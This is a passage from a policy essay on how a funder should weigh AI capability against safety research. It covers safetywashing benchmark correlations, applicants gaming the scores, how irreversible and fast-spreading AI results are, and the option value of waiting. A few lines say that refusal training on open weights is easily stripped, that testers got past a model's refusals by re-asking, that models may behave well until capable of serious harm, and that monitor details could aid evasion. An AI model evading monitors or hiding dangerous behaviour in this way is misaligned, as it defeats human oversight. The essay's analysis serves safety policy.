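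Nielsen replies that this isn't obvious, because a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence an example of differential development, and wonders whether opinion follows whatever people worry about most at the time. In 2002, many worried about nanotechnology. But he also finds it plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies may be essential. Sandberg describes a similar argument for a "cautious but speedy" approach to AI, since the present world is itself vulnerable, and says it remains widely debated.

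The case for a negative λ therefore depends on whether the system is safe when it arrives and on how large the other dangers are. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to be uncontrollable cannot count its help with other risks as a benefit, so for them the argument supports funding B before A, even if A would eventually be useful.

### Human feedback and what safety tests measure

The question of how to classify Project C resembles one of the field's oldest disputes, over whether training models on human feedback is safety research. Those who say it is distinguish what an AI system can do from how well people can direct it towards a goal. They also worry that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does, leaving it competent but pursuing the wrong goal. Critics reply that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to give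 answers people like, especially on tasks such as writing code and summarising documents, also makes it more capable in general.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 27 base models, which have been trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to answer users. They used 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single direction along which the models' scores varied most, and took each model's position along it as its capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores among chat models and 78% among base models.

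Finally, the team ranked the models by capability and by safety benchmark scores, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They recalculated safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability, chat models |
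|---|---|---|
| People prefer the model's answers | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Another AI model rates its conversation highly | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| It recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| It answers very hard science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| It resists tricks people have written to bypass its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
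| It does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the team treated correlations below 40% as low. About half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked general capability. A company could improve its results on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the improvement as safety progress, which the team calls safetywashing.

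The results for human preferences support the critics. Some of the best base models scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models, so raw ability can matter more to the score than the extra training meant to make models helpful. Chat models were also worse than base models at judging how likely they were to be right, with errors 11.5% larger on average on one measure.

But this does not settle whether human feedback helps safety, because the study compared finished models, not the same model before and after a particular safety method. A high correlation shows that a better score is weak evidence of safety progress, since capability alone could have produced it. A method that improved the score without changing the model's general abilities would still be useful. The preference benchmarks may hardly measure rare and dangerous behaviour, which matters if the aim is to prevent it.

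The negative correlations are also useful to a funder. In this sample, the more capable models had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Scaling up did not solve these problems, so a safety grant aimed at them is less likely to pay for an improvement that would have come anyway.

The models are from mid-2024 or earlier and far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the exact percentages are out of date. Correlations change as models improve. Ren and colleagues think that some older tests, built from questions designed to fool the models of their time, may once have measured something separate from capability, but by 2024 one of them had an 81.5% correlation with capability.

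The problem has since moved from benchmarks to rules about computing power. Gan, writing in November 2026, notes that outsiders can detect and count computing power fairly well, but find it harder to tell whether a laboratory is using it for safety or capability research. In Gan's model, a regulator can fix a safety share before knowing how safety research works and lose little by it, unless safety work also advances capability. This side effect, called spillover, changes how much the regulator loses by fixing a share, and therefore which shares it can accept. A later section works out the value of knowing whether spillover exists.

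### Whether safety research can make things worse

Some people think that even a project that adds no capability in the narrow sense can do harm, by making a dangerous system fit to release. For example, an AI agent that sometimes deletes its customers' files will not sell. If safety researchers fix the fault, the company uses the agent more widely and earns more money to build a stronger one. The company may also accept more risk than society would.

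Take a system that would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if released. Its developer will tolerate 10%, and a research project reduces the danger to 9%. If the developer would otherwise have kept the system locked up, the research has raised the risk from zero to 9%. If the developer would have released it anyway, perhaps because it underestimated the danger, the research has cut the risk from 30% to 9%. The project reduces risk on average if the chance that the developer would have released the system anyway is above 30%. (These figures are also invented, and they assume that the system would otherwise never be released.)

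The case for safety research therefore depends partly on how much restraint developers would show without it. Competition strengthens the case by making restraint less likely. Even in Gan's race model, where laboratories speed up when safety improves, the faster pace cancels only part of the gain.

Another question is whether small, visible failures have the same causes as catastrophic ones. If they do, fixing the small failures also makes a catastrophe less likely. If they don't, a model may behave well until it is capable enough to do serious damage, and years of fixes will have given its developers false confidence. Funding the fixes would then be worse than it looks, and s could be negative.

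The case for funding safety work is stronger for some projects than for others. Companies already pay to stop failures that embarrass them or annoy customers, so a grant for that work changes little and mostly helps the product. Research on dangers that appear only in much more powerful systems has less commercial use now, so a grant is more likely to increase the amount done. Tests for dangerous abilities can give a developer a reason not to release a system, but a weak test that every model passes would give it a reason to release.

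### Whether safety research needs the frontier

The opposite worry is that a funder who avoids capability research will deprive safety researchers of the systems they need to study. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. Researchers working on older ones could spend years on faults that disappear with scale and miss those that get worse. Ren and colleagues' results give this some support, since scores on some safety measures rose while others fell as models became more capable.

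However, the fund does not have to pay for building a frontier model to support research that requires one. The laboratories will train their next models with or without help from a $100 million fund. The fund can buy access to models, pay for computing to test them, or negotiate access as a condition of its other grants. Researchers can also compare existing models of different sizes, as Ren and colleagues did, to see which problems shrink and which grow as models get larger. These trends give some warning about the next model before anyone builds it, but they cannot reveal a danger that no existing model shows.

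The scoring rule can include the argument by adding the value of any safety research A makes possible to A's safety gain. At λ = 0.5, B scores 5.5, so A's safety gain would have to rise from 1 to more than 10.5 for A to be the better grant. At λ = 0.1, it would have to exceed 6.9. Someone who makes this argument for a capability project should therefore be able to name the safety research it would make possible and explain why that research can't be done with existing models.

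The argument is much stronger when lack of access is the real obstacle. A public computing cluster that lets university groups run large open-weight models may have a large c, because people will use it for all kinds of work, but it could also have a larger s than any single safety project. Reserving some computing time for safety work would raise s without changing the machine.

### Checking a proposal, and getting round the check

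A funder can turn Ren and colleagues' procedure into a check on applications. Applicants name the safety measure they expect to improve and report its correlation with general capability across a range of models. If the correlation is high, they run a stricter test that compares the same model with and without the new method, using the same computing power, on both safety and general capability. The change in the safety measure is evidence about s, and the change in general capability is evidence about c.

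Benchmarks will miss some spillover, such as what a developer could learn from the studies of emerging abilities described earlier. So the funder should also ask who outside the project would use the result first, and whether a company would pay for it to improve its products. It should also ask whether larger models already do better on the problem without any special method. If they do, most of the promised safety gain would probably come without the grant.

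Applicants have an incentive to make c look small. With λ at 0.5, project C is worth 4.5 and loses to B. If C's team reports a capability gain of 2 instead of 5, its value rises to 6 and it wins. Project A's team could instead inflate s. A generally more capable model will probably score higher on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, so the team could present those results as safety gains without falsifying anything.

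Ren and colleagues list framing work to suit grant-makers as one source of safetywashing, along with companies' public relations and the habit of treating anything by a well-known safety team as safety research. Their example of a small change of label is BBQ, a benchmark for bias in language models. It includes ambiguous questions, where the model should admit that it cannot tell, and clear ones with a definite answer. Results on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, and results on the clear ones had a correlation of 76.8%. The benchmark's designers included the clear questions only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported the results on them as a safety measure.

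Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. A team that reports Brier scores across several models can therefore present an increase in accuracy as an improvement in calibration.

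Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't guarantee a test's quality. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero and would measure nothing. Applicants can also lower the correlation by choosing models of similar ability, because small differences are easily lost in noise. Asking people to hold the model constant hasn't worked well either. Image recognition researchers once used robustness measures that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them.

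The fund therefore must choose the models and the tests itself, preferably after applications close. It can hide applicants' names from the reviewers who score s and c, so that a famous safety team gets no advantage. Nielsen recommends regular independent evaluations from diverse sources, because a project's likely effects can change during the work. A fund that pays in stages can repeat the tests before each payment.

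Scores also weaken the incentive to cheat. Under a 20/80 split, a team that gets its project relabelled from capability to safety competes for $80 million instead of $20 million. Under the scoring rule, hiding one unit of capability raises the project's assessed value by only λ. But small understatements are harder to catch, and the fund may get many of them instead of a few blatant ones.

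## Judging whether a research result can be recalled

The scores s and c are estimates, and some will be wrong. The harm from a wrong score depends on whether anyone can correct the mistake later. If the imaginary fund pays for a training course that turns out to be useless, it can stop paying and lose only the money it has spent. If it pays for a cheaper way to train models, and the method turns out to be most useful to people who write malicious software, they can still use the method after the fund stops paying.

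### Research money as a one-way lever

The argument for treating research grants differently from other policies has four steps:

1. A government can repeal a tax, a rule or a subsidy that turns out badly.
2. It cannot repeal knowledge. A method that researchers have found still exists after the grant ends.
3. Other people can use the method without the funder's money or permission.
4. A grant for capability research therefore needs a stronger justification than a policy that the government could reverse.

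Several authors defend parts of this argument. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says that releasing an open-weight model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) extends the point to capability in general, since developers can copy a gain in a model's ability almost instantly and distribute it as software at little extra cost. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that governments should intervene only in AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. These sources discuss releasing and regulating AI systems, and step 4 extends their reasoning to grants.

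A project needs a stronger justification the less of its damage anyone can still prevent. Suppose a project will bring either $50 million of benefit a year for ten years or $50 million of harm a year for ten years, and the board learns which after one year. Let B be the total benefit of a good result and H the total harm of a bad one, after any attempt to undo it. The project is worth funding if the chance of a good result is above H/(H + B).

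If the fund can undo a bad result completely after the first year, H is $50 million, B is $500 million, and the chance has to be above 9%. If it can undo nothing, H is also $500 million and the chance has to be above 50%. If it can prevent half of the remaining harm, the chance has to be above about 35%. Step 4 is therefore right in this example, but the size of the difference varies by project, and the fund has to estimate it.

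### How results get out

Most public funders deliberately release results through publication. A journal can withdraw a paper, but its readers still know what it said, so any control has to come before publication. Researchers can delay the paper or leave out details, and a government can classify the work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) reports that leading companies already publish fewer papers about their improvements, and it recommends classification only for extremely narrow and dangerous subjects. Regulators would struggle to know which ideas mattered, as Soviet censors did when they let Ufimtsev publish his work on radar. Making researchers register every possible breakthrough would burden them for an uncertain benefit. The paper also suggests that governments could buy the patents on dangerous advances, which would still reward inventors. This might restrain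 companies that obey the law, but it would not restrain anyone else, because a patent publicly describes the invention.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including a lot that nobody wrote down. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* discusses transfers of talent and industrial espionage as threats to the West's lead, though it says both will matter less if open-source developers overtake the companies. Employers cannot take back what a former employee knows, but they can slow its spread with secrecy agreements and contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. California, where several of the leading laboratories are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts of the second kind.

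An open-weight release gives people the finished model. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model, and AISI describes the loss of these options as permanent. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often remove that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got round this by asking a few more times. A developer can delay a release or offer the model only on its own servers at first, but it can do very little after releasing the weights. Open-weight releases also have large benefits, since users can run the model privately and adapt it, and some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

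Even when a model stays on its developer's servers, others can copy some of its abilities by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, quotes a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 that accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier systems. Developers can limit how many answers an account gets and block suspicious accounts. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone probably won't be enough, since they are unlikely to change the incentives that make distillation attractive. Blocking an account also doesn't remove a model that its owner has already trained.

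Stealing a model's weights has the same result as an open release if the thief shares them. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that a thief cannot copy stolen centrifuges or uranium ore but can spread copies of stolen weights across the internet. Good security makes theft harder, but it is expensive, and the specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues doubted that $10 million would advance it much.

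The last route is to reproduce the result, which requires no leak and keeps getting cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) estimates that training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, which would mean the cost halved about every seven months. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. Export controls on chips and rules for cloud companies can slow the fall in cost for particular buyers, but nobody has a practical way to make an old capability expensive again.

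Keeping a method secret delays a rival only until the rival gets it by the fastest remaining route. If the rival could learn the method from a paper today, rediscover it in nine months or steal it in twelve, keeping the paper secret gains nine months. Better security would add nothing, because the rival would rediscover the method before stealing it. If rediscovery would instead take five years, secrecy gains twelve months and better security becomes worth paying for. A funder deciding whether secrecy is worthwhile should therefore first ask how long others would take to find the same thing themselves.

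### How long a lead lasts

The best measurements of diffusion compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Each score has a margin of error of several points, and these two models' margins overlap, so the average is more reliable than any single pair.

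Epoch AI published the four-month figure on 29 May 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can understand photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. AISI treats the simulation result as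 weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

AISI's gap was six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025 and has since shrunk, while Epoch AI's has grown a little. These findings may not conflict, because AISI measures hacking and Epoch AI measures general ability, but a funder should not assume that the lag is heading in one direction. It also varies with how fast the frontier is moving. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and it warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match them. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that in a later British and American test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels of an exploit-writing test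 built from 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser.

An open model's lag can mean the time since a closed model reached the same level, or the best closed model's current lead in score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives both for GLM-5.2, using a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, and the best closed model at that point scored 60. Someone worried about a particular dangerous ability needs the first measure, because it gives the time between a closed model having that ability and anyone being able to download a model that has it.

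Prices have fallen quickly too. AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model, cost per task | Open-weight model of similar ability, cost per task | Months between releases | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 5 | 45 times |

These costs are for using the models at advertised prices and exclude development. They cover only tasks that were easy for both models, and V4-Pro did worse than Opus 4.5 in the long simulated attacks, so the 45-fold fall overstates how much cheaper the whole capability has become. Even the smaller fall is large for a four-month period.

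Most of the closed models belong to companies that try to protect them. The imaginary fund's published results have no such protection, so rivals can start copying them on the first day.

### What falling costs do to controls

Falling costs make it harder every year for a government to keep a dangerous capability away from people it doesn't trust, even if the rules stay the same. Sytsma (2026) models this in a RAND report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*. In the model, once somebody has demonstrated a capability at the frontier, better hardware, better algorithms and the spread of knowledge reduce the cost of reproducing it.

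As a capability becomes easier to acquire, more potential users find it worth having. The authorities are willing to let only some of them have it, and must watch, block or punish a growing number of others. At some point this may take more effort than they can sustain.

Suppose that reproducing a capability costs $100 million at first and that the cost halves every year. Ten groups would pay $100 million, and the number doubles each time the price halves. The government accepts eight groups, has $100 million a year for enforcement, and spends $2 million a year on each of the others. These figures are invented, as are those for a cheaper method of enforcement, whose cost grows only with the square root of the number of groups.

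| Year | Cost of the capability | Groups that want it | Unwelcome groups | Enforcement at $2 million each | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 2 | $4 million | $8 million |
| 1 | $50 million | 20 | 12 | $24 million | $21 million |
| 2 | $25 million | 40 | 32 | $64 million | $34 million |
| 3 | $12.5 million | 80 | 72 | $144 million | $51 million |
| 4 | $6.25 million | 160 | 152 | $304 million | $74 million |
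| 5 | $3.1 million | 320 | 312 | $624 million | $106 million |

Ordinary enforcement fails in year 3, and the cheaper method fails in year 5. An export control that doubled the price would delay each failure by one year. This illustrates Sytsma's point that such tools give governments a limited amount of time, which they can extend by investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of people they must monitor.

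A capability grant can use up the window. If the fund pays for a published method that halves the cost of the capability, every date in the table comes a year earlier, which cancels the effect of the export control. The $10 million the fund spent would not appear in the government's accounts of what went wrong.

Failure isn't certain in Sytsma's model, because it requires several conditions to hold together, and policy can influence some of them. In the example, failure depends on the number of interested groups doubling every year, but very few people want a biological weapon at any price. If only 50 groups would ever want the capability, the government would never have more than 42 to watch, at $84 million a year, and its budget would last. The argument is strongest for capabilities with many ordinary uses, because the authorities then have to pick out the few dangerous users among many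 harmless ones.

Sytsma recommends using the time to develop defences further along the path from a model to a disaster. Someone who gets good advice from an AI system on growing a pathogen still has to obtain the materials, which may stay scarce and controllable even after the model is widespread and can no longer be controlled. Similarly, one of the nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks in another RAND report, which RAND (2026) summarised in August, is to widen the screening of customers and products for the ingredients of such weapons.

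Raising prices can also backfire, depending on which price rises. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) studies how users move between channels that society can monitor and channels it cannot. For instance, if a monitored service costs a company $10 a task and running an open-weight model on its own machines costs $12, a licensing rule that adds $5 to the service will push the company to the open-weight model. A $5 tax on the machines would keep it on the monitored service. If the open-weight model costs $0.28, the company will use it under either measure.

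### Knowledge that people have lost or held back

The second step of the argument, that knowledge stays, has exceptions. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that people could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. Designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from one another and cannot fully write down. If the designers retired without training successors, anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of the skill, even with the documents. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test a copy until 1949.

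The United States later lost some of this knowledge by accident. In the 1980s it made a classified material called Fogbank for one of its warheads, then closed the plant. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who had made Fogbank were gone and the records were sparse, so relearning how to make it took years and a great deal of money.

Some AI research probably relies on tacit knowledge, as bomb design does. Training a very large model without the run failing halfway depends partly on the judgement of a few experienced people, which a rival doesn't acquire by reading the paper. If a grant mainly produces skill in one team, the result is easier to contain than it looks. A trained model is different, because anyone can run it without knowing how its makers trained it. Tacit knowledge also fades only if people stop practising. Governments can reassign the few bomb designers they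 employ, but thousands of people in competing companies train AI models every day.

Governments have also restrained technologies that they could have built. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) explains why this worked, at least partly, for weapons. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons need facilities that inspectors can look for. Chemical and biological weapons also carry a strong taboo. A nuclear weapon costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so only a few states had to agree. According to the paper, none of this applies to AI, because software is easy to hide, leading the field brings prestige, and the cost of entry is low and falling.

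This contrast between visible bioweapons facilities and unverifiable AI development is too neat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme for years, so its facilities were not that visible. The paper calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", which is fair for copying a finished model but much too strong for training a frontier one, because outsiders can detect and count large amounts of computing power fairly well, as Gan noted. The paper also puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars, far below Anthropic's recent spending.

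Matching an old model is getting cheaper, while building the best one is getting more expensive. Restraint is therefore more plausible at the frontier, where a few companies would have to agree, than a year or two behind it, where nearly anyone could break the agreement. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* similarly argues that a rule for every model above a fixed level of ability will cover more and more small developers, perhaps eventually including private individuals, while a rule for only the most capable models of the moment stays manageable.

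Opinions differ on how much export controls achieve. During the Cold War, Western countries jointly restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and American Action Forum, a US policy institute, concludes that the controls delayed their adversaries without stopping them from getting the technology. Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, says that China's best AI chips are falling further behind American ones, in significant part because of the controls. Both can be right, since a delay of several years is temporary but still useful if someone takes advantage of the extra time.

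### Policies that are hard to repeal

The first step of the argument is also weaker than it sounds, because repealing a policy doesn't restore what was there before. If a government subsidises data centres for five years and then stops, the buildings and power lines remain, as do the companies and towns that depend on them and will campaign to bring the subsidy back. An agency set up to enforce a rule may outlive the reason for it. Fist and colleagues want governments to avoid creating regulatory machinery that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Misuse would be less of a worry if such machinery were easy to dismantle.

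Not funding research can have lasting effects too. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in artificial general intelligence that reinforces itself, because the leader earns more from its systems, invests more in the next ones and pulls further ahead. If AI develops this way, a country that doesn't fund capability research could fall behind and be unable to catch up. The measured lags suggest that this hasn't happened yet, at least between closed and open-weight models, since four months is a small lead. But the lags compare only the models' abilities, and the feedback RAND describes also depends on money and customers.

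Refusing to fund research also cannot be entirely undone. Some people will die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure, and funding the research later would be too late for them. A bad tax can have lasting effects too, even after it is repealed, though usually fewer than a published method does. Grants and taxes therefore differ in how far they can be reversed, but only by degree.

### When the result is a safety result

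Safety knowledge spreads by the same routes, which is usually good. A reliable way to stop AI agents from breaking into other people's computers protects far more people if every developer copies it. Trout treats such research as close to a public good and suggests requiring AI companies to insure themselves jointly. The insurer would then in effect be a shared research project, and copying would help everyone who paid. But insurers can't be expected to fund speculative new techniques unrelated to the products they insure, so this work would still need grants.

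Irreversibility can count in favour of a safety grant. Suppose a subsidy for safer AI does $50 million of good a year until the next government abolishes it after four years, for a total of $200 million. A safety method that does the same amount of good each year for ten years brings $500 million, regardless of who is in government. The threshold formula includes this, because B is larger when nobody can cancel the benefit. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution about research that may do harm, but gives little reason to avoid research that almost certainly won't.

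A few safety results are dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon has to contain questions about building one, and the right answers. A description of how a monitor for AI agents works could help people evade it. A fund that pays for either can publish the overall results and give the details only to developers and safety institutes.

Money for safety can also arrive too late, and that delay cannot be reversed. RAND warns that some biological safeguards will take years to build and test, and that waiting until the danger is undeniable would leave a gap with no protection. AISI regards the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. If a defence takes two years to build and the lag is five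 months, work has to begin 19 months before the first closed model has the dangerous ability. The funder will have to act on a forecast, because nobody will have demonstrated the danger yet.

### A scale from recallable to permanent

Few research results can be recalled completely. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser in Lawfare. It could withdraw them because they ran on servers it controlled, but it couldn't retrieve the answers users had already received.

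The table ranks the main kinds of result. The third column is a guess at the share of later harm a funder could still prevent after discovering a mistake, and the last column uses the earlier example of a project that does $50 million of good or harm a year for ten years. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

| Kind of result | What remains after the funder changes its mind | Later harm it can still prevent | Chance of a good result needed |
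|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a computing cluster, or to a model on its owner's servers | Whatever users have already made or learned | 90% | 16% |
| A finding that one team keeps secret | What the team knows, and any stolen copies | 70% | 27% |
| A finding shared with selected laboratories under contract | The same, with more people and more copies | 50% | 35% |
| A published idea that takes rare skill or enormous computing power to use | The idea, with few users until the costs fall | 25% | 44% |
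| A published method with working code | The method, which any competent group can use | 10% | 48% |
| An open-weight model | Every copy that anyone has downloaded | 0% | 50% |

A project belongs at the level of the most permanent thing it is likely to produce. The fund can switch off a public computing cluster, but if a user trains a model on it and releases the weights, the fund has helped pay for something it can't recall, which belongs at the bottom of the table. It could avoid this by making users agree in advance not to release models above a certain level of ability.

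Of the three applications scored earlier, project A, the cheaper training method, belongs with the published methods, so before funding it the fund should be nearly as sure as if it could never correct a mistake. Project B, the monitor for AI agents, is just as permanent, but the fund would have little reason to recall it. Project C, which makes models follow instructions more reliably, is harder to judge because that reliability helps criminals as well as careful companies. The fund could let A's team publish the idea and keep the code private, which would move the project up one level, but if the method is simple, that would last only until someone else writes the code.

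## Deciding whether to fund capability work now or wait

The board could wait a year before deciding on project A, the cheaper training method. It could use that time to study the likely harm, then fund the project if the findings are reassuring. Waiting would delay a good project, but economists have worked out how to weigh that delay against what the fund might learn.

### Option value and its conditions

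The method began with disputes about wild land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knew how much people would value it undeveloped. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Planners who compare the expected benefits of building with those of never building undervalue waiting, because a society that waits can still build later, perhaps with better information, but cannot get the wilderness back once it has built. The OECD calls this extra value of waiting quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It applies even to planners who care only about the average outcome and not about risk.

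*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, applies the same reasoning to business. A firm that can postpone building a factory holds an option, which it gives up when it builds. It should therefore build only when the factory is worth enough to cover both its cost and the lost option. Suppose the factory's value fluctuates by about 20% a year, the interest rate is 4%, and each year of delay costs the firm income equal to 4% of the factory's value. The firm should then wait until the factory is worth twice its cost.

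Waiting has option value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision cannot be fully reversed, and information arrives during the wait. If the board already knew whether a method was harmful, waiting would teach it nothing. If it could fully undo a mistake, it could fund the project now and stop if the method proved harmful. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes this point about firms, for which uncertainty has no effect on the timing of a fully reversible investment. If no information will arrive, the board will face the same choice next year with less to gain.

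### A project that might do harm

Suppose a capability project has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case it brings $60 million of benefit after paying for the grant. Otherwise it does $140 million of harm. The figures are invented. Funding it now is worth

0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 140 = 48 − 28 = $20 million.

If the board waits a year and learns for certain whether the project is harmful, it will fund the project only if it is harmless. The delay cuts the benefit to $50 million, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 50, or $40 million. Funding the project now has a positive expected value, but waiting is better because it gives up $8 million of expected benefit to avoid $28 million of expected harm.

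The result changes when the conditions do.

| Situation | Fund now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of study reveals any harm, and nobody can recall the result | $20 million | $40 million | Wait |
| The fund can recall a harmful result at a loss of $20 million | $44 million | $40 million | Fund now |
| Only doing the work reveals the harm | $20 million | $12 million | Fund now |
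| A rival has a 50% chance of producing the result anyway | $20 million | $30 million | Wait |

A board that ignored the option to wait would fund this project if it was more than 70% sure the project was harmless. Given the option to wait, the board should be more than 93% sure before funding it now. The higher threshold is H/(H + B − B′), where H is the harm, B the benefit now and B′ the benefit after a delay. A project that loses little by waiting should start now only if it is almost certainly safe. Project B, the monitor for AI agents, could plausibly meet that standard, but project A probably could not.

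*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how Dixit and Pindyck's option value relates to the older one, and the example shows why the two are easy to confuse. Waiting is worth $40 million with the information and $12 million without it, so the information adds $28 million to the value of waiting. But going ahead today is worth $20 million, so waiting and learning improves on the fund's best alternative by only $20 million, which is the most the board should pay for the year's study.

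### Imperfect information

A year of study may not settle the matter. Let λ be the chance that the study detects a harmful project (here, λ is not the harm of a unit of capability). If the study finds nothing, the fund goes ahead. Under this rule, waiting is worth $(12 + 28λ) million, which beats funding now only when λ is above about 29%. Each increase of ten percentage points in λ adds $2.8 million to the value of waiting, so a fund that waits should also pay for tests that could change its decision.

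This also limits how long to wait. Suppose that λ is 30% and that each year's delay costs another $10 million of benefit. Waiting for one year is then worth $20.4 million, barely more than funding now. If the study finds nothing in that year, the chance of harm falls from 20% to about 15%. Funding the project at that point is worth $21.7 million, compared with $19.4 million for waiting a second year, so the board should fund it. When learning is slow, the calculation therefore favors funding soon, which answers the objection that option value is an excuse for endless delay.

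### Recalling the result, and rivals

If the fund can recall a harmful result and limit the damage to $20 million, funding now is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 20, or $44 million. Funding now and waiting are worth the same if the damage is $40 million, which requires preventing about 71% of the harm. The rough percentages given earlier suggest that the fund should provide access to a computing cluster now, since it could prevent 90% of the harm. For a finding that one team keeps secret, it could prevent 70%, so the two options are almost tied. For a published method, it could prevent only 10%, so funding now is worth just $22.8 million and the fund should wait.

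Suppose that if the fund waits, a rival will produce the same result this year with probability q. If the rival does, the outcome is worth $20 million, the same as if the fund had paid for the work. Otherwise, waiting is worth $40 million. The average gain from waiting is therefore 20 × (1 − q) million dollars, which shrinks as a rival becomes more likely to succeed and reaches zero when the rival is certain to. Because the gain is never negative, rivalry by itself doesn't make funding better than waiting, and the fund may save its grant money by letting the rival pay.

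Funding now is better than waiting only if it also changes what the rival does. Suppose a careless rival's version would do $200 million of harm instead of $140 million, and the fund's version would replace it. The rival's result is then worth 48 − 40, or $8 million, and waiting is worth 40 − 32q, so funding now is better when q is above 62.5%. This is a simple form of the race argument, and it fails here, as before, because the fund publishes everything.

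### When the theory weakens

The original results covered cases where the only choices are to build or not build, or where benefits rise in proportion to the amount built. A funder can also fund part of a project. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when developers can choose any level of development between none and all.

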